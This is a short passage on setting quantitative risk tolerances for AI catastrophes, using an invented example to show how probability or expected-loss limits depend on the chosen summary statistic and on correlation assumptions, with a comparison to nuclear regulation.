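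A number alone would not define such a tolerance. If the limit were a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the invented catastrophe would pass at its median of 1 in 10,000 and its average of 1 in 3,250, but fail at its 95th percentile of 1 in 850. If the limit were an expected loss of $10 billion a year, a developer could pass or fail depending on the correlation it chose. Touzet and colleagues ask for models that account for dependence, which existing work on AI tends to neglect. Before seeing any developer's results, a regulator would also have to specify which summary statistic to compare with the limit, as the nuclear commission did with the mean, and the largest loss the model may assume.
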